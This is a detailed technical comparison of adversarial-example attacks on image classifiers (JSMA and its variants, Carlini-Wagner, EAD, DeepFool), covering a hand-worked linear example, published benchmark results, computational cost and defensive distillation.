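The simplest way to build an L1 version of CW-L2 would be to add the penalty to its loss and leave everything else alone. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it hardly worked. These are average-case results on MNIST, with the EN rule for EAD:

| $\beta$ | EAD: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | tanh: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
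| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 23.11 | 2.013 | 0.517 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 22.42 | 1.977 | 0.512 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 22.27 | 2.026 | 0.530 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 cut EAD's L1 distance by 40% but increased its L2 and L-infinity distances. The tanh version's L1 distance fell by less than 1%. Replacing Adam with AdaGrad, RMSProp or plain stochastic gradient descent made no real difference.

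They attribute this to the corner in the L1 penalty. The penalty pushes a pixel down with strength $\beta$ when it is slightly brighter than its original value and up with equal strength when it is slightly darker, so a gradient-based optimiser tends to step back and forth across the original value without landing on it. The shrink-and-threshold step avoids this because its middle branch sets the pixel directly to the original value.

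Tanh also rules out ISTA as a fix. ISTA's three branches are correct because the L1 penalty is V-shaped in each pixel. In the tanh variable $w$, the penalty is a curve whose steepness depends on the pixel's brightness, so subtracting a constant from $w$ no longer solves a useful minimisation problem. Black pixels are also slow to return to black because tanh is nearly flat there.

All this is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The tanh version puts $\beta$ into its loss, where 0.01 means 0.01. If EAD used the printed step, its L1 penalty at the same nominal $\beta$ was at least a hundred times stronger. A fairer match for the tanh version at 0.01 is EAD at 0.0001, whose effective weight starts at 0.01 and rises to about 0.3. On that basis, and measured against each method's own result at $\beta = 0$, the reductions in L1 distance are much closer:

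| | tanh at $\beta = 0.01$ | EAD at $\beta = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 7% | 9% |
| MNIST, average case | 1% | 7% |
| MNIST, worst case | 3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, average case | 15% | 22% |

EAD still does better in every row, though its penalty was also stronger for most of the run. The average-case figures are somewhat noisy because the targets are random, which may be why the tanh version's L1 distance rose at $\beta = 0.0001$. A proper test would run the tanh version with weights of 0.1 and 1, but Chen and colleagues stopped at 0.01.

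## The three attacks worked by hand on one small classifier

On a linear classifier with a few inputs, all three attacks can be worked out by hand. The classifier below is an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. It has two classes and four features, and every feature starts at 0.2. With weights $w = (4, 3, 1, 0)$, the logits of the target and source classes are

$$Z_t = w \cdot x, \qquad Z_s = 7.2 - w \cdot x$$

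At the start $w \cdot x = 1.6$, so the target's logit is 1.6 and the source's is 5.6. The source leads by 4, and the target has a probability of about 1.8%.

A change $d$ raises the target's logit by $w \cdot d$ and lowers the source's by the same amount, which reduces the lead to $4 - 2\,w \cdot d$. The attack succeeds when $w \cdot d$ reaches 2, since a tie counts as a success here. Feature 1 has the most effect per unit of change and feature 4 has none. No feature can rise by more than 0.8, because 1 is the maximum.

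### JSMA overshoots

The source's slopes are the negatives of the target's, so the score of a pair is the square of its summed weights. Features 1 and 2 score $7^2 = 49$, well ahead of features 1 and 3 with 25. With $\theta = 1$, JSMA sets both to 1 and stops, because the label has changed:

$$d = (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0), \qquad w \cdot d = 5.6$$

This perturbation has an L0 distance of 2, an L1 distance of 1.6 and an L2 distance of 1.13. It is 2.8 times as large as the attack needed, and the target class now leads by 7.2. $\Upsilon$ must be at least 50% because a single step changes half the features.

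A search over single features would change only feature 1, for an L1 distance of 0.8. Features 1, 2 and 3 each pass both sign conditions alone, so changing a second feature is unnecessary. Even this single change overshoots, with $w \cdot d = 3.2$.

Smaller steps fix most of this. With $\theta = 0.1$, the pair search picks features 1 and 2 three times in a row and stops at $(0.3, 0.3, 0, 0)$, where $w \cdot d = 2.1$. The L1 distance falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the L0 distance, the number of changed features, stays at 2.

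### CW-L2 and the weight c

The smallest L2 change goes straight towards the boundary, in the direction of $w$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for a linear classifier, which divides the gap by the squared length of its slope and multiplies by the slope. Here that gives

$$d = \frac{2w}{26} = (0.308, 0.231, 0.077, 0)$$

with an L0 distance of 3, an L1 distance of 0.615 and an L2 distance of 0.392. Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so even the weak feature 3 changes a little.

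CW-L2 has to reach this point by minimising

$$\|d\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max(4 - 2\,w \cdot d,\ 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope is zero at $d = cw$, where $w \cdot d = 26c$, which reaches 2 at $c = 1/13$, or about 0.077. With a smaller $c$, the attack stops before the boundary and fails. At $c = 0.05$, for example, it settles at $(0.2, 0.15, 0.05, 0)$ and the source still leads by 1.4.

With any $c$ above 1/13, the minimum stays at $2w/26$, because $f$ is zero beyond the boundary. In optimisation theory, this is called an exact penalty. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the general condition that the weight must exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier (the rate at which the best achievable objective worsens as the constraint tightens). In this example the multiplier is 1/13.

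The sharp corner in $f$ makes this possible. According to *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018), a smooth penalty isn't exact in general. Squaring $f$, for instance, would remove the corner, and then

$$w \cdot d = \frac{208c}{1 + 104c}$$

which gets closer and closer to 2 but never reaches it, however large $c$ is.

The cross-entropy loss has the opposite problem. With two classes, it equals $\log(1 + e^{4 - 2w \cdot d})$, which keeps falling after the label has changed. The attack succeeds once $c$ reaches 2/13, but increasing $c$ beyond that moves the image further past the boundary. At $c = 1$, the L2 distance is 0.59, about 50% more than is needed to change the label.

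#### Why real networks are less forgiving

On a linear classifier, the smallest $c$ that works is twice the initial gap divided by the squared length of the gap's slope, here $8/104$. If the slope were ten times as steep and the gap the same, the threshold would be a hundred times lower. Both the gap and the slope vary across real images and networks. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and models, which is why CW-L2 needs its computationally intensive search. The attack proposed in that paper adjusts the weight while it runs.

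A large $c$ also does less harm here than on a real network. With $c = 10$ and a step size of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent makes the change $(0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0)$, which puts the image far past the boundary. From there only the distance term has a slope, and each step shrinks the change by 2%. After 47 of these steps the image is still on the target's side, with an L2 distance of 0.395, within 1% of the minimum. The large first step does no harm because it goes in the right direction, which isn't guaranteed on a real network, where the boundary is curved.

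#### Rounding undoes the result

The starting brightness of 0.2 is level 51 of 255 in an 8-bit image. The CW-L2 answer raises the first three features by 78.5, 58.8 and 19.6 levels, and saving the image rounds these to 78, 59 and 20. Success requires a weighted total of 510 levels, but

$$4 \times 78 + 3 \times 59 + 20 = 509$$

The saved image therefore gets its original label back, with the source ahead by 0.008. Raising feature 1 by one more level brings the total to 513 and restores the target label. Carlini and Wagner make this kind of repair with a greedy search after rounding.

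### CW-L0 and CW-L-infinity

CW-L0 starts from the CW-L2 answer and repeatedly freezes the least useful feature. It freezes feature 4 first, then feature 3, which leaves $(0.32, 0.24, 0, 0)$. Freezing feature 2 next leaves $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$. Freezing feature 1 as well would make the attack fail, so CW-L0 stops with one changed feature. JSMA's pair search changes two features and moves each further.

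For L-infinity, the best answer is to raise the three useful features equally, to $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0)$. CW-L-infinity gets close by lowering its ceiling by 10% at a time. The ceiling can fall to 0.254, but the next value, 0.229, is too low for any solution.

### The elastic-net solution

EAD adds $\beta\|d\|_1$ to the objective. If $c$ is large enough for the attack to succeed, the exact solution has the form

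$$d_i = \max\left(\frac{\lambda w_i - \beta}{2},\ 0\right)$$

where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes $w \cdot d = 2$.

Let $\beta = 0.5$ and suppose that only features 1 and 2 change. Then $25\lambda - 7\beta = 4$, so $\lambda = 0.3$ and

$$d = (0.35, 0.2, 0, 0)$$

Feature 3 does stay at zero, because its $\lambda w_i$ is 0.3, less than 0.5. The L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance is 0.55 and the L2 distance is 0.403. The L1 distance is 11% lower than with CW-L2, and the L2 distance is 3% higher.

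This solution has the lowest elastic-net distortion, $0.5\|d\|_1 + \|d\|_2^2$, at 0.4375. The CW-L2 change scores 0.4615 and $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ scores 0.5.

The L1 penalty also raises the $c$ that the attack needs to succeed. At $\beta = 0.5$, $c$ must be at least 0.15, about twice the CW-L2 threshold. When $c$ is below 0.0625, the attack changes no features, whereas CW-L2 changes the input slightly at any positive $c$.

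As $\beta$ rises, the features drop out in order of weight:

- Below 0.222, features 1, 2 and 3 all change.
- From 0.222 to 3, only features 1 and 2 change.
- From 3 upwards, only feature 1 changes, and the answer is $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$.

That last answer also has the smallest possible L1 distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula for the distance from a point to a flat boundary. For L1, this distance is the required $w \cdot d$ divided by the largest weight, or $2/4$ here. Increasing $\beta$ beyond 3 therefore can't improve the solution.

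These are exact solutions of the objective, but the algorithm that Chen and colleagues published wouldn't return them at the same $\beta$. Its shrinking step leaves out the step size, so with a step size of 0.01, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.5 acts like a weight of 50. At that weight, if the algorithm started from the original image, feature 1 couldn't move until $c$ exceeded 6.25. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.005 would give the intended weight at the first step. At the algorithm's default settings, the effective weight rises through all three cases in the list during a single run.

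### Asking for more confidence

With a confidence of $\kappa$, the target must lead by $\kappa$ instead of just drawing level, so the attack needs

$$w \cdot d \geq 2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}$$

At $\kappa = 4$, the requirement doubles from 2 to 4, and so do the CW-L2 change and the smallest $c$ that works. EAD at $\beta = 0.5$ gives $(0.67, 0.44, 0, 0)$. Above $\kappa = 5$, feature 3 starts to change again, because the L2 penalty on large changes to the other two outweighs the reduction in L1 from leaving feature 3 unchanged.

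The limits on the features also affect the smallest L1 change. Changing feature 1 alone is enough up to $\kappa = 2.4$, where it reaches its limit of 1. Beyond that, feature 2 has to supply the rest of the change. Similarly, the solver in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which uses a linear approximation of a network's boundary, excludes each feature that reaches its limit and continues with the others.

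With every useful feature at 1, $w \cdot d$ is $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$, so no image can meet a $\kappa$ above 8.8. With $\kappa$ set to 10, the attack reports failure even when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 99.98%.

Confidence also explains JSMA's large changes. JSMA has no $\kappa$, but its pair search ended with a lead of 7.2. JSMA's change is exactly the smallest L1 change that gives this lead, and its L2 distance of 1.13 is only slightly more than the 1.10 of CW-L2 at $\kappa = 7.2$. JSMA chose good features, and nearly all of its excess change came from changing them too much.

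Here are all the results, with $\kappa = 0$ unless the row gives another value:

| Attack | Change $d$ | $w \cdot d$ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, pairs, $\theta = 1$ | (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.131 | 0.8 |
| JSMA, single features, $\theta = 1$ | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| JSMA, pairs, $\theta = 0.1$ | (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) | 2.1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
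| CW-L2 | (0.308, 0.231, 0.077, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.615 | 0.392 | 0.308 |
| CW-L0 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CW-L-infinity, best possible | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Elastic net, $\beta = 0.1$ | (0.319, 0.227, 0.042, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.588 | 0.394 | 0.319 |
| Elastic net, $\beta = 0.5$ | (0.35, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.35 |
| Elastic net, $\beta \geq 3$ | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
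| CW-L2, $\kappa = 4$ | (0.615, 0.462, 0.154, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1.231 | 0.784 | 0.615 |
| Elastic net, $\beta = 0.5$, $\kappa = 4$ | (0.67, 0.44, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.802 | 0.67 |

### What a linear classifier leaves out

The slopes in this example are the same everywhere, so the attacker could compute them once and solve the rest on paper. In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) studies networks that are linear within each of a huge number of regions. Finding the smallest change inside one region is easy, but there are too many regions to check them all. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that the full problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

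The linear formula is still useful if the attacker keeps recomputing it. DeepFool treats the network as linear, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. On a LeNet trained on MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool changed images by an average of 20% of their L2 length and took 110 milliseconds per image, while the penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues changed them by 25% and took more than four seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool finds the smallest change, because it is greedy.

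Having only two classes hides other difficulties. Lowering the source's logit always helps the target here, but with ten classes a third class may end up with the highest logit instead. With two classes, JSMA-Z also never rejects a pixel for raising an irrelevant logit, and there are no easy or hard target labels to compare. The example has too few features to show how many feature changes a sparse attack can avoid, because CW-L2 makes only one small change that EAD can remove.

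Every attack in the table succeeds because the gradients are accurate and point straight at the boundary. A linear example with well-scaled logits therefore can't show what happens when a network's gradients are close to zero or point the wrong way.

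## Ordinary image classifiers: success, size of change and cost

On a network without defences, JSMA, CW and EAD nearly always reach the target label if nothing limits the size of the change. Success rates are therefore of little use for judging which attack is better, and it is more useful to compare how much each attack changes the image and how much computation it needs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on JSMA and CW in 2016 and on CW and EAD in 2017, and neither set covers all three attacks.

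### JSMA and CW-L0

Carlini and Wagner trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The first labelled 99.5% of test images correctly and the second 80%. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and counted an attack as a success whenever it reached the target label, however many pixels it had changed. For JSMA they used the code in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, after making it 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. These are the average L0 distances:

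| | MNIST: best | average | worst | CIFAR-10: best | average | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every success rate was 100%, except for JSMA-Z's worst case on MNIST, at 98%.

CW-L0 changes the fewest pixels in every column, and its lead grows with the difficulty of the target. On MNIST, JSMA-Z changes 2.4 times as many pixels as CW-L0 in the best case and 5.5 times as many in the worst. The gap probably widens because harder targets take more iterations, and JSMA never undoes a poor choice, while CW-L0 readjusts all the remaining pixels after each removal.

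In Carlini and Wagner's tests, JSMA-F beats JSMA-Z on MNIST but needs nearly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu later found JSMA-F far better on both datasets. Carlini and Wagner don't explain their result. Their CIFAR-10 network overfits heavily, with 98% accuracy on its training images, so one guess is that it is too confident in some labels for the slopes of its probabilities to guide the attack well.

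When Carlini and Wagner repeated the 2015 experiment with a completely black starting image, none of the CW examples resembled its target digit, unlike some of JSMA's. JSMA probably produced digit shapes because it changed more pixels than it needed to get the target classification.

#### Pixels or colour values

The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to interpret because L0 can mean the number of changed pixels or the number of changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner say they compared the attacks both ways, but they don't specify in their results which count they used for the CIFAR-10 averages.

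In the average case, CW-L0 changes fewer pixels than JSMA-Z even if the figures mix the two units in the way least fair to JSMA-Z, counting its 58 changes as colour values and CW-L0's 13 as pixels. Those 58 values could lie in as few as 20 pixels, so JSMA-Z could be changing only 1.5 times as many pixels as CW-L0, instead of 4.5 times. MNIST doesn't have this problem because each pixel has only one value.

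#### Why JSMA's success rate varies

JSMA succeeded in 97% of attempts in its original 2015 experiment and in practically all attempts in the 2016 experiment. The main difference is that the 2015 experiment stopped each attack at 112 changed pixels, while the 2016 one set no limit. JSMA-Z's worst-case average on MNIST is 180 pixels, so many of those attacks would have failed under the 112-pixel limit. The limit may not explain the whole difference in success rates, since Papernot and colleagues found that raising it barely improved the success rate on their network.

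JSMA's success rate also depends on the network. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* reports a rate of 87.3% on MNIST test images, with the same limit of 112 pixels but a different LeNet. On a second LeNet the rate was 96.7%, although the two networks classified normal test images almost equally well, with accuracies of 99.49% and 98.94% respectively.

#### The zero on ImageNet

JSMA's success rate on ImageNet is recorded as 0% because Carlini and Wagner couldn't run its pair search on images of that size. The zero means that JSMA is impractical on such images, not that it would choose the wrong pixels if it had enough computing time.

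CW-L0 always succeeded on the same network, Inception v3. It made an average of 48 changes in untargeted attacks, 410 when the target was random and 5,200 when the target was the least likely label. If each change is one pixel, the 410 changes cover about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 changes on MNIST.

### CW-L2 and CW-L-infinity

DeepFool was the closest competitor to CW-L2 in the 2016 experiments. It is untargeted, so it can be compared only with CW-L2's results in the easiest cases. DeepFool's average L2 distances were 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, while CW-L2's were 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32.

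CW-L-infinity had a smaller advantage over the iterative gradient-sign attack. For random targets, its average L-infinity distances were 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, compared with 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01 for the iterative attack. In the best case on CIFAR-10, the iterative attack had the smaller distance, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, so Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones is slightly too strong. The one-step gradient-sign attack was much weaker, reaching a random target in 42% of attempts on MNIST and 2% on ImageNet, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the best step size for each image.

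Carlini and Wagner also report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one level, or about 0.004. That was their average change for untargeted attacks, but the average was 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for random targets and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the least likely targets, so one level can't have been enough for every target.

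### CW-L2 and EAD

Chen and colleagues compared EAD with CW-L2 and with iterative gradient attacks. They attacked 1,000 correctly labelled images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks based on Carlini and Wagner's, and 100 ImageNet images on Inception v3, with nine wrong labels as targets. EAD ran with $\beta = 0.001$, and both EAD and CW-L2 with $\kappa = 0$. These are the average-case distances:

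| | MNIST: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | CIFAR-10: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | ImageNet: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.03 |
| EAD, EN rule | 17.4 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 | 6.066 | 0.613 | 0.17 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 | 32.94 | 2.606 | 0.591 | 17.53 | 0.502 | 0.055 | 526.4 | 1.609 | 0.054 |
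| Iterative gradient, L-infinity | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.01 |

All the attacks had a success rate of 100%, apart from the L1 gradient attack on ImageNet, which reached 77%.

EAD produces the smallest L1 distances on all three datasets, CW-L2 the smallest L2 distances, and the L-infinity gradient attack the smallest L-infinity distances. These results suggest that each attack does best on the distance it minimises, but they don't show that either EAD or CW-L2 is stronger in general.

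The exception is the L1 gradient attack, compared with which EAD makes changes that are 47% to 87% smaller in L1 distance. The gradient attack steps along the gradient and uses the L1 distance only to set the step length, so it changes every feature that affects the loss. To change the loss the most per unit of L1, it would have to change only the feature with the steepest slope.

Another small exception is the worst case on MNIST, where EAD with the EN rule has an average L2 distance of 2.582, below CW-L2's 2.639. EAD's optimiser is the likely cause, because it also found smaller L2 changes than CW-L2 on these hard targets when the L1 penalty was zero.

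#### The large gap on ImageNet

EAD's L1 advantage is much greater on ImageNet than on the smaller images. With the EN rule, it lowers the L1 distance by 23% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The increase in L2 distance also grows, from 1% on MNIST to 122% on ImageNet.

The quantity $(L_1/L_2)^2$ gives a rough count of altered colour values. On ImageNet, CW-L2's distances correspond to about 108,000 equally altered values out of 268,203, while EAD's correspond to about 2,000 with the EN rule and 660 with the L1 rule. The gap is probably so large because $\beta$ was the same on all three datasets. CW-L2 changes each ImageNet colour value by an average of 0.0009, less than the $\beta$ of 0.001, and EAD resets any change that small after a gradient step.

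With EAD's L1 rule, the most altered colour value moves by an average of 0.293, or about 75 of the 256 brightness levels, compared with 8 for CW-L2. Chen and colleagues describe EAD's examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they show sample images and report no test with human viewers.

They also argue that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient for evaluating robustness, because EAD always succeeds despite making large changes by both measures. The distances are better evidence for this than the success rate. A defence that stopped every ImageNet attack with an L2 distance below 1 would block a typical CW-L2 example but not a typical EAD one, even though the EAD example has less than a third of the L1 distance.

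#### The same attack in two papers

Both papers report average L2 distances for CW-L2, and they differ noticeably:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.972 | 0.392 | 0.705 |

The papers used different images and random targets, and some settings also differed. Chen and colleagues attacked only images that the network labelled correctly, whereas Carlini and Wagner included misclassified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Small differences between attacks therefore mean little when the figures come from different papers.

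### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Weighted and Taylor JSMA, the two variants from *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, correct JSMA-Z's equal treatment of all the logits.

Weighted JSMA multiplies the slope of each non-target logit by that class's current probability. For a single feature, the two parts of the score become

$$A = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad B = \sum_{j \neq t} F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

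The rest of the algorithm stays the same. A feature or pair must have a positive $A$ and a negative $B$, and the attack picks the one with the largest $-A \times B$. The weights come from the slope of the logarithm of the target's probability, which equals $(1 - F_t)A - B$. If $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative, this slope is positive, so a small increase in the feature makes the target more probable, which JSMA-Z's conditions don't guarantee.

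In the earlier example, JSMA-Z rejected a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15 and lowered the current label's by 4. Weighted JSMA would accept that pixel. If the current label has a probability of 0.99 and the least likely class has a probability near 0, the weighted $B$ is about −4 and the score is about 40.

Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far a feature can still rise. It multiplies the slopes in both $A$ and $B$ by $1 - x_i$, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of raising the feature to its maximum. A pixel at brightness 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so it scores one hundredth as much as a black pixel with the same slopes.

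The targeted tests used every correctly labelled test image from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and all nine wrong labels. Each attack could change up to 14.5% of the features on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10, or 112 features in both cases:

| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST: features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
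| CIFAR-10: features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

The averages probably understate the improvement because they cover only successful attempts, and the new variants succeeded on many hard cases where plain JSMA failed. The targeted tests show an improvement over JSMA-Z, but they don't include JSMA-F, which already gives little weight to improbable classes. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST results suggest that JSMA-F might have closed part of the gap.

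The untargeted tests used GTSRB, a dataset of small colour photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They included Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA, which chooses its own target and direction, and a weighted version of it. These are the results for the first 1,000 test images, with the limit again at 3.7% of features:

| | Success rate | Features changed | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
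| JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Weighted JSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| CW-L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

CW-L0 still changed the fewest features, but it took three days. Maximal Weighted JSMA changed about two more features per image and was 41 times faster. Its success rate was also slightly higher, possibly because the limit on changed features applied to CW-L0 too.

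On CIFAR-10, CW-L0 took more than an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples on a graphics processor, while Weighted and Taylor JSMA took 100 seconds. This is the basis for the paper's claim that the two JSMA variants are over 50 times faster. CW-L0 was too slow for a full test, so it was tested on only 100 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 24.97 colour values on average, about a third fewer than Taylor JSMA. Weighted and Taylor JSMA still search over pairs, so they are no more practical on ImageNet than the original JSMA.

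### Gradients and running times

Counting gradient computations is one way to compare cost without depending on the hardware. Each one takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. For one image and one target, the settings above give these approximate totals:

| Attack | How the count arises | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | one step | 1 |
| JSMA-Z, average case on MNIST | 28 steps, two gradients each | 56 |
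| JSMA at its limit of 112 pixels | 56 steps, two gradients each | 112 |
| CW-L2 or EAD, as Chen and colleagues ran them | 9 values of $c$, 1,000 iterations each | 9,000 |
| Iterative gradient, as Chen and colleagues ran it | 1,000 budgets, 10 iterations each | 10,000 |
| CW-L2 with its original defaults | 9 values of $c$, up to 10,000 iterations each | up to 90,000 |

Chen and colleagues gave CW-L2 and EAD the same number of gradients, so neither got its smaller distances by searching longer. The iterative attack needed 10,000 gradients because they searched for the smallest limit on the size of the change that still worked, but it needs only ten if the attacker sets that limit in advance.

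CW-L0 has no fixed number of descent steps. If it freezes one pixel per round, going from 784 pixels to 16 takes 768 rounds, each with its own descent. Starting from the previous solution keeps each round short, but an ImageNet photograph with 89,401 pixels would need tens of thousands of rounds.

By this count, JSMA appears to need less than a hundredth of the computation of CW-L2, but a gradient count leaves out JSMA's search over pairs, because comparing pairs doesn't use the network. At the first step on CIFAR-10, JSMA compares about 4.7 million pairs, roughly 15 times as many as on MNIST. This search makes JSMA impossible to run on ImageNet.

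Running time covers every step of an attack, but it also depends on how well the code is written. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds of CW-L2 attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made the attack 10 to 100 times faster, but they didn't do this for CW-L0, CW-L-infinity or JSMA. They didn't publish exact times because they considered an unfair comparison worse than none. They roughly estimated that CW-L0 was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA and significantly faster than the original JSMA code. The estimate of 2 to 10 is far from the factor of 50 in the later CIFAR-10 test.

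Batching can also hide differences in speed between attacks. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, JSMA took 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, and Taylor JSMA took 2,797. In batches of 1,000, every variant took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest image finishes.

On GTSRB, plain JSMA took nearly five times as long as Weighted JSMA, which suggests that its code was slower. If failed attacks ran to the limit of 56 steps, plain JSMA averaged about 14 steps per image and Weighted JSMA about 11. The weighting adds negligible work to each step, so plain JSMA should have taken only about 30% longer. The plain JSMA baseline was a reimplementation because the original untargeted code wasn't available.

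Computation time matters little to someone attacking a single image. Carlini and Wagner report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. It becomes a serious obstacle for a defender who wants to train on adversarial examples. Running CW-L2 or EAD once on each of the 60,000 MNIST training images, at 9,000 gradients per image, would take 540 million gradient computations.

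## Defensively distilled networks

Defensive distillation stopped JSMA almost completely in 2015, but CW and EAD still succeed for every target class on distilled networks. The defence makes one kind of gradient too small to use but does not remove the adversarial examples.

### How the defence works

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It has four steps:

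1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, dividing its logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

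The recorded probabilities, or soft labels, hold more information than a plain label. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that training on such labels would keep the second network from overfitting its training images.

Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at $T = 1$, but 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329 at $T = 100$. To produce the first set of probabilities at $T = 100$, a network needs logits of 300, 100 and 0. Step 4 then removes the division by $T$, which makes the top class $e^{200}$ times as probable as the second.

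Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input, because the slope of each probability contains a factor of $1/T$. That holds for fixed logits, but training raises the logits roughly in proportion to $T$, and the factor disappears when $T$ returns to 1. They answered that the weights keep the lower sensitivity, but said this needed more formal analysis. They also pointed out that training would ideally make the second network copy the teacher's outputs exactly, which gives no reason to expect it to be more robust than the teacher.

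### The original results

Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 test images from each dataset, aiming each at its nine wrong labels and allowing at most 112 changed features. They used JSMA-F, the version that takes gradients of the probabilities. These are some of its success rates:

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
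| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The last MNIST figure is 4 successes in 900 attempts. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, so the defence seemed to have almost no downside.

In the $T = 1$ row, the second network trains on soft labels with no extra temperature, and JSMA-F does about as well as on an ordinary network. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the temperature rather than from the information in the soft labels.

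They also reported that the smallest change needed on MNIST rose from 1.55% of features to 14.08%. But JSMA stopped at 112 features (14.29%), so the second figure probably reflects little more than that limit.

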